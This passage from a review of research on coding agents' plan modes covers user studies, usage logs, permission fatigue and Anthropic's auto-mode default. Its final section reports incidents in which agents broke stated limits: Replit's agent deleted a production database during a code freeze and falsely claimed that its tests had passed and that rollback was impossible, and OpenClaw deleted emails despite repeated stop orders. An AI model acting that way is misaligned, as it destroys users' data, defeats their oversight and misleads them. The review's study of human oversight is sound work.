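Editing improved the plan only in Task 1. The user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan has two main steps, logging in and conducting "foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase and the sale listed under the second as 2.1 and 2.2. The assistant turns each main step into exactly one action, a rule that a tutorial had explained. It therefore bought the euros, treated step 2 as finished and never sold the dollars. Participants could fix this by splitting step 2 in two. With editing, about 14 of the 121 participants got both transactions,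 compared with none without it.

A reader who compared that plan with the request would have found both transactions and no misunderstanding. They could see the problem only if they knew how the software would turn the text into actions. Few users of a commercial agent know that, and most plan modes offer no tutorial on it.

In task 4, success fell from about 92% to about 79% when people could edit the plan, which was already correct. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except that Thursday's should move to 8:00 in the evening. The plan sets the weekday alarm, cancels Thursday's and creates the new one. People may have made needless corrections because the first step is headed "Set the alarm for every day", although the line below it specifies Monday to Friday, or because moving an alarm from morning to evening looks like a mistake. Calibrated trust also fell, partly because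 people kept trusting plans they had made worse.

The earlier formula left out the harm users do by editing good plans, and these results give a rough idea of its size. On average across the table, editing raised success by about three percentage points on the flawed plans and lowered it by about six on the good ones. If nine plans in ten are good, as in the worked example, these effects would lower overall success by about five points. That is a pessimistic estimate for a modern agent. Only the gain on task 1 and the loss on task 4 were statistically significant, the assistant was unusually rigid in interpreting plans, and correcting a real misunderstanding would probably help much more than tidying a step. On the other hand, He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the harm may be slightly understated.

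People who could edit also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans. They became no better at judging which plans to trust, though lower confidence might have helped those who trusted too much. Some participants thought the plans were far too detailed.

### Skimming and careful reading that fails

A user who approves a flawed plan may have skimmed past the flaw, or may have read the flawed line carefully and seen nothing wrong with it. A shorter plan helps a user who skims, but does little for one who read every word without knowing that the assistant performs one action per step.

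He and colleagues recorded judgments, edits and results, so they could tell when someone approved a flawed plan but not why. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which sounds like skimming. The many edits suggest that others read the plans quite closely.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of how people read. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) explains the two usual measures. In a *fixation*, the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds and the reader takes in what is there. A *saccade* is the jump from one fixation to the next. Short jumps suggest detailed reading, while long ones suggest scanning and perhaps skipping.

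In an eye-tracking experiment, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it. The label made participants fixate on the code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. The length of their eye movements between fixations hardly changed, so they seem to have spent more time on the code without reading it in finer detail.

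Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and did not score whether they found the faults. The design can therefore detect skimming, but not a participant who studies a faulty line for a minute and thinks it is fine. Another finding is more directly relevant to read-backs. The label included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review, either as a requirement to check against or as background. Evidently, some people do compare work with the original request when they can see both.

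Some evidence also suggests that people can examine a plan more critically than they usually do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance more than the other prompts the researchers tried, without adding to mental load.

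### Finding errors when asked to look

People do far better when they are told to look for errors in a short text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Each problem appeared in six formats: a bare answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan that the model then works through (plan-first), a series of smaller questions, a vote among several attempts, and a reusable template applied to the problem.

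The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats, so that no format could look better just because its answers were right more often. They then inserted a single error into some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. Participants had to say which step contained an error, if any. The table gives the results for three of the formats.

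| | Plan first | Plain step by step | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it as most helpful overall | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| Noticed that a flawed solution had an error | 23 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 26 |
| Picked the right step, among those who named one | 12 of 21 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 21 |
| Raised a false alarm about a correct solution | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |

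Most people preferred plan-first solutions, but that format was one of the worst for checking the work. Readers nearly always sensed that something was wrong but often blamed the wrong step, finding the exact error 57% of the time, against 95% with plain reasoning. One possible reason is that a plan-first solution covers the same steps twice, in the plan and in the working, so readers can't easily tell where the error began. For a user correcting an agent, blaming the wrong step could be as bad as noticing nothing, because the agent might change a sound step and keep the faulty one.

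The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the percentages suggest. The gap between 19.2% and 7.7% comes from only three answers, so it could easily be due to chance, and Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as an alarm. The difference in finding the right step is much too large to be likely by chance.

Even so, rates like these would matter a great deal in practice, because most restatements are presumably correct. If the agent misunderstands 100 of 1,000 requests, as in the earlier example, users with the plan-first rates would raise about 173 false alarms and notice about 96 real errors, so nearly two out of three objections would be mistaken. With the plain-reasoning rates, they would raise about 69 false alarms and notice about 92 real errors. Users outside an experiment would probably raise fewer false alarms, because the participants knew they were looking for errors and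 roughly half of what they saw contained one.

The same instruction largely stops participants from skimming, so the experiment mostly detects failures of careful reading, such as noticing an error but putting it in the wrong place. It doesn't show how often users would skim if nobody had asked them to search.

These were also puzzle solutions, not agents' plans. They averaged about four steps, and everything needed to check them was on the screen. A reader can't work out from the text whether a plan to clean up old logs is correct, because that depends on the auditor's request, which the user knows about but the plan doesn't mention. A plan-first solution also includes the finished working, which a read-back can't include yet. The detection rates above 90% are therefore best taken as a ceiling. They show that people can find a visible error in a short text if they try, and that an *n* above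 0.30 is well within human ability.

### Silent defects in finished code

Users of a coding agent aren't told when its work contains an error, and the available tests may not reveal it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recreated that situation with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each had a coding agent write six small functions. Unknown to them, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a required test in two, and had a *silent defect*, an error the required test did not reveal, in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned that the required test covered only basic functions.

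In one task, the agent had to add up what each member of a club owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example did not reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and a refund of the same amount would have seen a total above zero and known that something was wrong.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of twelve people fixed the refund error, but only one in twelve fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into one booking. The rate rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

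Dissanayake and colleagues also coded what participants did before handing over their work, so their experiment is the best of the group at distinguishing not checking from checking unsuccessfully.

| How the attempt ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required test | 6 |
| Only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check of a requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
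| A check exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant resolved the defect | 28 |

Outright neglect was rare, and in 65 of the 71 cases participants did more than the study required. The most common failure was a check too general to reveal anything, such as asking the agent to "check the code". Whether that counts as skimming depends partly on the definition, since the person has made an effort but hasn't examined any particular part of the work. The clearest failures of careful checking came from the five people who saw the evidence and misread it.

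Participants usually didn't realize that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for unresolved ones.

Resolved defects took an average of 10.8 minutes and unresolved ones 5.8. Anyone who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it, so this difference doesn't show that slower work finds more errors. The link between time and success also doesn't hold between tasks. The merged classes, which nearly everybody missed, took 8.7 minutes on average, and the refund task took 6.1. More time may still help a given person on a given task, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

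Gaze was a poor guide to whether participants resolved a defect. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and not the other made more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. The researchers therefore could not tell from eye tracking in a single task whether someone was overseeing the agent well. This is a further reason for caution about studies that record gaze without scoring what people find.

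### After a visible failure

A failed test made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If the effect is real, a single success is enough to make people less careful, and users of an agent that is usually right will seldom be alert.

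The samples are too small to rely on. The 9% comes from six people and is oddly low, since participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved about 39% of silent defects. If a failure makes people more careful and the effect then wears off, they should return to roughly that level. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but much of it may be due to chance.

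Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check than before, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that users could get better at reading plans if they found out which of the plans they had approved were wrong, and few users get that feedback systematically.

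### What carries over from code to plans

The 39% isn't an estimate of *n* for plans, where people might do better or worse. They might do better because a plan is usually shorter than the code that follows from it and is in ordinary language, and because users know what they wanted, whereas these participants were working from a stranger's list of requirements. They might do worse because nobody can run a plan. The most effective check in the experiment was to invent an example that would expose the error, and a person reading a plan can do this only in their head.

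The need for a specific check should also apply to read-backs. A user who asks whether the plan for the log task seems sensible is doing much the same as the participants who reran the supplied example. A specific check would be to ask what will happen to the files the auditor may want. The result on confidence probably applies too. A user's feeling that they understood the plan they approved is weak evidence that it contains no mistake, and an agent's maker would be unwise to treat quick, confident approvals as a sign that read-backs are working.

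Beginners' low success rate also matters because agents let people get work done that they couldn't do themselves. The plan may be the only part of that work they can read. They can check its aim, but they will have trouble judging a step such as sorting records by arrival time.

### Watching the plan and the actions together

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people struggle to keep an agent's plan in view and compare it with what the agent does. This check could help users guard against departures from a plan they approved. The study examined how agents that operate websites by clicking and typing cope with manipulative page designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. In one part of the study, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. The screen showed the agent's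 plan as text in one panel and its actions in another.

Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the panels and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Some stopped following the actions and followed only the plan, so they could miss the agent departing from it. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent was doing something. Participants also tended to look only at the item the agent had picked. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and later realised they might be too small.

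Supervision still helped. On ten of the sixteen designs, people avoided more of the manipulation when they watched the agent than when they worked alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. For pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Much of the gain came from people cautiously ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Participants also nearly always examined an action when the agent stopped and asked them to confirm it. A pause at the right moment seems to demand less of people than continuous watching.

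Tang and colleagues relied on what participants said after each task and on whether they had avoided the manipulation. This can show that people felt overloaded, but it can't reliably distinguish people who skimmed from people who watched carefully and still missed something, because people can't report an action they didn't see. The participants were also watching recordings, with none of their own purchases or data at risk, and had not approved the plan beforehand.

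None of these experiments set out to test whether approving a plan makes people relax afterwards, but He and colleagues' four groups allow a rough comparison. All the participants who supervised the execution had seen the plan, and about half of them had also been able to edit it. If being able to edit the plan made people complacent, that half should have supervised worse. They finished with correct results in 56% of tasks, compared with 53% for supervisors who could not edit the plan, and their trust in the execution was equally well calibrated. However, the software made both groups approve every action, so they had little opportunity to look away. Even with that safeguard, more than three-quarters of them got the wrong result on the task involving a trip to Japan.

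## What developers report and what usage records show

In the experiments on checking plans, people mostly worked on tasks that someone else had chosen, and lost nothing if the result was wrong. Developers who use coding agents at work can compare a plan with their own aims, and they have to deal with the consequences if the result is wrong. In interviews, they can explain how they use plans, though they may describe their own behavior too favorably. Usage records cover far more people and show what they clicked, but not why.

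### How developers plan with agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve used agents daily for work, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers asked an agent for a plan, questioned parts of it (one would ask why it needed two classes), and had the agent revise it. When an agent kept misunderstanding in planning mode, one developer wrote the central piece of code and let the agent build around it. Developers also divided work into small pieces they could test separately, which left the agent fewer decisions to get wrong. They put in this effort early because they expected it to save them reviewing and repairing code later.

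Developers often didn't know how much to specify. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may only add T to the route, whereas a good programmer would see that the code needs a new setting for the length of the stop. A read-back wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, because "stop at T" matches the request and the developer may not have thought about the length of the stop either.

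Developers also found it hard to put their goals into words. Some felt they were over-explaining, for instance by telling the agent to use Python when that seemed obvious. Another compared writing a prompt to composing a coherent story in about 15 seconds. A plan can help, since it's easier to object to a proposal than to write a complete specification from nothing.

### Plans as a substitute for checking the work

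Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing finished work. The first, for which they cite five of the 17 developers, was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. These developers judged the output partly by how good the plan looked, and read the plan instead of the code. One said they just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another found checking every step too slow, and had switched to a series of documents that ended in tasks a model could "blindly follow".

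The shortcut depends on agents keeping to their plans, which they often failed to do in the runs that Oota and colleagues studied. The developers' agents may have done better, because their tasks were fairly small. But a developer who reviews the work by rereading the plan can't tell whether the agent departed from it. In the log task, the plan would still read "compress and keep" after the agent had deleted the files.

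The developers interviewed rarely monitored agents during a task, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and there was little to watch. There was no comparison group that worked without plans, so we can't tell whether, or by how much, approving a plan made developers watch less.

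Some developers were much more thorough. One read and approved every line of code in serious projects, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. But reading every line does not guarantee that a developer understands the code. Another developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

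### Fatigue and refused requests

In a later study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked at permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, so the shares overlap.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
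|---|---|
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Sometimes cutting short or skipping the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
| Skimming permission requests | 33.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |

Fewer than half of the developers said they read the requests carefully, and people probably overstate how careful they are. The interviewees blamed the number of prompts and the pressure to deliver. One said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and decided to read nothing, test the result and ship it.

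Users will probably tire of plans more slowly than of permission prompts, because they make one decision about a plan but may have to answer dozens of prompts. But a plan takes longer to read, so a developer who is short on time has more reason to skip it.

The study has only one developer's account of what happens when an agent changes course. While debugging with Codex, the developer refused several permission requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may have a legitimate alternative, but the developer couldn't tell whether this one respected the limits.

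They recommend that permission systems keep a user's limits in place when an agent changes its plan, and let the user reject a whole approach as well as a single action. In the log task, refusing `rm -r logs/archive` blocks only that command, so the agent could still move the folder somewhere that the system empties every night. A read-back is a good time for the user to set the broader limit.

### How often developers ask for plans

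*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public record of developers using plan mode. It contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers of public software projects who agreed to have them logged. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

The agents presented a plan for approval 2,966 times. If all the plans came from Claude Code, that is about one for every four of its sessions. Some sessions contained several plans, so fewer than a quarter of the sessions can have included one. Agents switched themselves into plan mode only 608 times, which suggests users started most of the planning. Agents made 8,601 calls to ask multiple-choice questions, nearly three times the number of plans.

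A single project's log shows a similar pattern. *Codified Context* (2026) covers 283 sessions over 70 days. About 13% of them followed a sequence of planning, execution and review, and in the rest the developer went straight to building or debugging. Large companies can now track their own use of plan mode in GitHub's Copilot assistant, according to *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026), but GitHub published no usage numbers with the announcement.

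Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified 14% of the sessions as mainly planning or exploring, based on their transcripts. That figure doesn't measure how often people use plan mode, because a session with two minutes of planning and an hour of coding would count as coding.

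In the same analysis, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This suggests that users have views about the aim of the work, and a read-back could reveal that the agent has misunderstood those views. But if a plan is full of implementation detail, users mainly have to check decisions they usually leave to the agent.

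Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 public software projects for saved agent plans, looking in folders where Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini users might keep them. They found 85 plan files in ten projects. Of these, 54 included implementation steps, 46 included the places to change, and 40 included tests or other checks.

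These plans were also long, averaging 876 words. At four words a second, the average plan takes about 3 minutes 40 seconds to read, and the longest, at 5,227 words, takes about 22 minutes. The earlier worked example assumed two minutes for reading and waiting. Changing only that figure to 3 minutes 40 seconds turns the example's gain of 1.4 minutes per request into a loss of about 0.3 minutes.

The sample can't represent plans in general, because one developer contributed 67 of the 85 files and most users presumably never save their plans in a public project. It also doesn't show whether people read the plans. Each of 78 files appears in only one commit, so the developers didn't revise them after saving them, but they could have edited them heavily or not at all before that.

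### What rejected plans reveal

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is good evidence that users don't approve every plan automatically.

The public sessions suggest a similar rate. Users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and in 14.7% of those the agent's last tool call presented a plan, although such calls made up only 0.1% of the tool calls that Baumann and colleagues recorded. If these shares hold for all 229,000 prompts in the dataset, users interrupted just after a plan about 1,500 times, or after half the plans presented. If only 69% of the prompts came from Claude Code, matching its share of sessions, users interrupted after about 35% of plans. Both estimates are rough, and they would be lower if many interruptions came before the agent had used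 any tool. The dataset also leaves out sessions whose work the developer abandoned completely, which may include some of the worst plans.

A rejection rate of 39% doesn't mean that users notice 39% of misunderstandings. If agents misread one request in ten, as in the worked example, then at least 29 of the 39 plans rejected in every hundred were rejected for other reasons. Those users may have wanted a different method, thought of something new, or decided to do the work themselves. A user who rejects some plans may also approve others without reading them. People who choose plan mode are probably keener than most to check the agent's work.

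Rejections also add to reading time. If each rejected plan leads to a revised one with the same chance of rejection, a user sees an average of about 1.6 plans (1/0.61) for each one they approve.

Anthropic probably has the data to say more. According to *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, a developer found code for an experiment with four versions of the plan instructions. The strictest version limited plans to 40 lines and banned background sections. Claude Code recorded each plan's length, the version used, and whether the user approved the plan. The article presents the experiment as an attempt to find out whether shorter plans are approved faster, but this is a guess. *Anthropic, do not A/B test my workflow* (2026), a summary of the developer's complaint, reports a different explanation from a Claude Code engineer. The engineer said the test was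 meant to see whether shorter plans would make users hit their usage limits less often without worsening the results.

Approval rates from such an experiment would be hard to interpret. If users approved more of the 40-line plans, the plans might have been clearer, or they might have contained less to object to. To tell the difference, Anthropic would need to know which plans reflected a misunderstanding of the request.

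None of these records measures whether users read plans. They don't include how long a plan stayed on the screen before the user approved it, whether the user scrolled to the end, or how often users edited the text.

Developers' complaints give some idea of how many mistakes a plan could catch if developers read it carefully. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from the first release of SWE-chat, and used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of these episodes. In one case, a developer wanted numbered pages and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. A plan that mentioned scrolling would have given the developer a chance to object before the agent wrote any code.

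In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke a limit the developer had explicitly stated. Some agents may have missed the instruction, while others may have understood it and broken it anyway. A few developers had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and it kept asking. The counts leave out mistakes that developers missed or quietly fixed, so they can't show how common either problem is.

### Auto mode becomes the default

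On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August, so that the classifier, not the user, would review the agent's actions. Users who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. In late October, Anthropic extended the change to new sessions in most of its Claude apps for the same three subscriptions.

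Anthropic argued mainly that people weren't really reviewing permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, up from the 93% in an earlier Anthropic post that Salerno and colleagues cite. A high approval rate alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe. But many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

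Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session fits what the interviewees said about fatigue.

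Evidence from real sessions is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Users can still use plan mode under the new default to ask for a plan and reject it. But a user who approves a plan and continues in auto mode may not look at the work again until it is finished, so the plan becomes the main chance to correct a misunderstanding. The classifier isn't designed to correct misunderstandings. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic lists entering and leaving plan mode among the actions that go ahead without a classifier check.

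If people have limited attention in a session, fewer prompts could make the remaining read-backs more effective. The gap between 3% and 39% is consistent with this, but it could also arise because a plan contains more for a user to disagree with.

### Whether plan modes are still worth using

Developers disagree about plan modes. Most of what follows comes from individual developers describing their own projects, and several of them build or sell software for coding with agents.

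*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) describes the failure of Nuanced, a desktop coding app that Nadeem built around planning. The app discussed a task with the user, pointed out ambiguities, and produced a lasting specification for the user to approve before any coding. Early users had little interest in the specification. Nadeem also found it hard to read, so the team added a guided tour of the important parts. The tour only put more text on the screen, and it made Nadeem wonder why the full document existed.

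According to Nadeem, a plan serves to give the agent precise enough instructions and to help people understand what they are building. Nadeem thinks the first purpose is rapidly becoming obsolete, because better models can explore a codebase and make reasonable assumptions. Nadeem also thinks the second matters more than ever, but that plan modes serve it badly, particularly for people running several agents at once, and force users to finish thinking before they start building, even though people often learn what they want from a first attempt.

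The claim about better models is convincing for anything the agent can find in the project, but less so for facts only the user knows, such as the auditor's request.

A test by Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, gives Nadeem some support. *Is plan mode worth it?* compared Claude Code with and without plan mode on 22 tasks in real codebases, running each task five times per mode. Planning took longer, cost more and did not make the results more accurate. For example, on a task to add a command to a tool called uv, one version of planning came with a rise in the average score from 95 to 97, in cost from $1.47 to $2.99 and in time from 8 to 12 minutes. But the tasks came with fixed requirements, so there was probably little for a user to correct, which makes the test better evidence on whether planning helps the model than on whether a read-back helps the user.

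Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, is more worried that considered and arbitrary choices sound the same in a polished plan, so Leth ends up tidying the text and leaving the basic approach alone. In one project, Claude Code proposed keeping a user's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. The settings didn't sync, so the list had to move into the app's main data, which led to several further changes. The proposal didn't mark the choice as doubtful, and Leth caught the problem only because of past experience with apps that sync.

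Leth also finds that the model tends to back down when challenged, even when it was right. If that finding holds, some of the 39% of plans that users reject may get worse when the model revises them. Leth's remedy is a rule that the model must not change its position because of pushback alone, and must give the reason for any change.

In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる* (roughly "Trying to give up Claude Code's plan mode"; 竹内, 2026), Takeuchi, a developer at the Japanese company FIXER, describes approving plans almost automatically because they were long and plausible. The model followed each plan faithfully, but the plans used slightly different principles, so the code gradually became inconsistent, with new copies of functions that already existed. Because every plan looked reasonable on its own, Takeuchi never had an obvious reason to stop. An agent that kept to its plans more closely would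 not have prevented this.

Takeuchi switched to a short set of instructions that makes the agent ask one question at a time and recommend an answer, and recorded the decisions in separate files. Designing a small subscription-tracking app took about 20 questions and 40 minutes. To answer them, Takeuchi had to decide, for example, whether a paused gym membership should count towards monthly spending. Takeuchi admits that 40 minutes may seem long, and that members of a team might answer the same questions differently.

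Other developers have dropped plan mode for more mundane reasons. Ronacher never really took to it because an early version didn't inherit his permissions and kept prompting him for approval.

Tane (2026) had used Claude Code as a main development tool for about nine months when writing *How I Use Claude Code*. Tane's central rule is never to let the agent write code until Tane has reviewed and approved a written plan. Tane credits this rule with preventing wasted effort and keeping control of the work, and thinks the usual habit of prompting and then fixing errors fails on anything complicated. Anthropic similarly argues, in its lesson for engineering teams, that changing course before any code exists only means editing a document. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had reached the same conclusion from experience.

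Plans may be less useful now that coding agents have made many mistakes easier to undo. If an agent can rebuild a feature quickly, the user may learn more from a wrong first version than from spending four minutes reading the agent's plan. Rebuilding quickly doesn't help with deleted files, or with Takeuchi's inconsistencies, which became harder to remove as new code built on them.

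## Incidents in which agents broke instructions they had acknowledged

In two well-known cases, an agent deleted a user's data after the user had told it to ask first. In a third, an agent changed files while its plan mode was on. None of the three clearly shows an agent restating a rule, getting a "yes" and then breaking it. In the first case, the agent had apologised for ignoring instructions shortly before the deletion. In the second, it had spent weeks making suggestions and waiting for an answer. In the third, the assurance that the agent would wait came from the product, not from the agent itself.

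We can't estimate a failure rate from these incidents. When an agent describes a deletion, waits for approval and is told no, the exchange doesn't make the news, so we don't know how many successful read-backs there are for each incident. Most of the accounts also come from the users who suffered the loss.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit builds and runs apps from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it daily. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody changes the software. Hackaday (2025) quotes two rules from his screenshots of a file called `replit.md`, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing". The second rule in effect required a read-back before every change.

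Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that on the seventh day the agent wrote that it had been "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do. This apology is the nearest thing to an acknowledgement of his instructions before the deletion. Gil puts the deletion on the next day, and other reports put it on the ninth day. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July.

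The command had finished before Lemkin knew about it, and nothing had stopped the agent. The agent wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something must have happened since Lemkin's last login. It also wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. Records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies were gone. Lemkin described the project as a demo app containing real data, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, and put his loss at around 100 hours of work.

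Nothing in `npm run db:push` refers to deletion, so Lemkin's second rule would have helped him only if the agent had also explained what the command might do. But the rule was an instruction to the model, and the software ran the command without checking whether Lemkin had seen anything.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" when it saw an empty database, and several news reports repeated this as the cause. This is poor evidence of the cause, because the model produced the explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry question, and may have been writing what a person would say. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, something else may have emptied it. The agent also made false statements that Lemkin was able to check. It claimed that the app's unit tests, which check small pieces of code, had passed, and Lemkin caught this when a batch job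 failed and he pressed the agent to explain (Athrappully, *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, 2025). It also told him that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, but the rollback worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database (the one live users depend on). He called this unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem.

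A clearer case of the agent acknowledging an instruction and then breaking it came two days later, on 20 July, and did less damage. The agent had already written that it had broken the earlier freeze and violated Lemkin's instructions. Lemkin tried to freeze the code again and posted that no app of this kind could enforce a freeze. By his account, the agent changed the code seconds later. His post is the only evidence for this, but it suggests that a full written confession did little to make the agent follow the rule.

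Replit's main remedy was to start giving each app separate development and production databases, a change that arrived on the Monday after the incident, according to HackerNoon. Previously, an app's preview, test and live versions had shared one database. The remedy didn't require the agent to behave any better, because if the databases had been separate, the agent could have broken the same rule by running the same command during development without touching the live records.

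Masad also promised better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for discussing ideas without risk to the code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze. The doubt is reasonable, since the mode protects the code only while it is on. SaaStr also says the agent made the false statement about rollback because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which Replit has since provided.

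Replit now says that when a user publishes changes to the live database, it flags any that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a migrated copy. This is closer to what Lemkin asked for in his second rule, and it doesn't depend on the agent remembering to do it.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, where having it suggest actions before taking them worked well. In February 2026, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

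The agent began deleting messages in bulk. In Yue's screenshot, which Willison (2026) transcribes, she asked at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. One included a comment describing a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February unless it was on a list of messages to keep.

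That comment was an accurate restatement, and Yue could read it on her phone. It failed as a read-back because nothing made the agent wait for her answer. The agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time Yue ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing, which was essentially the arrangement it had just broken.

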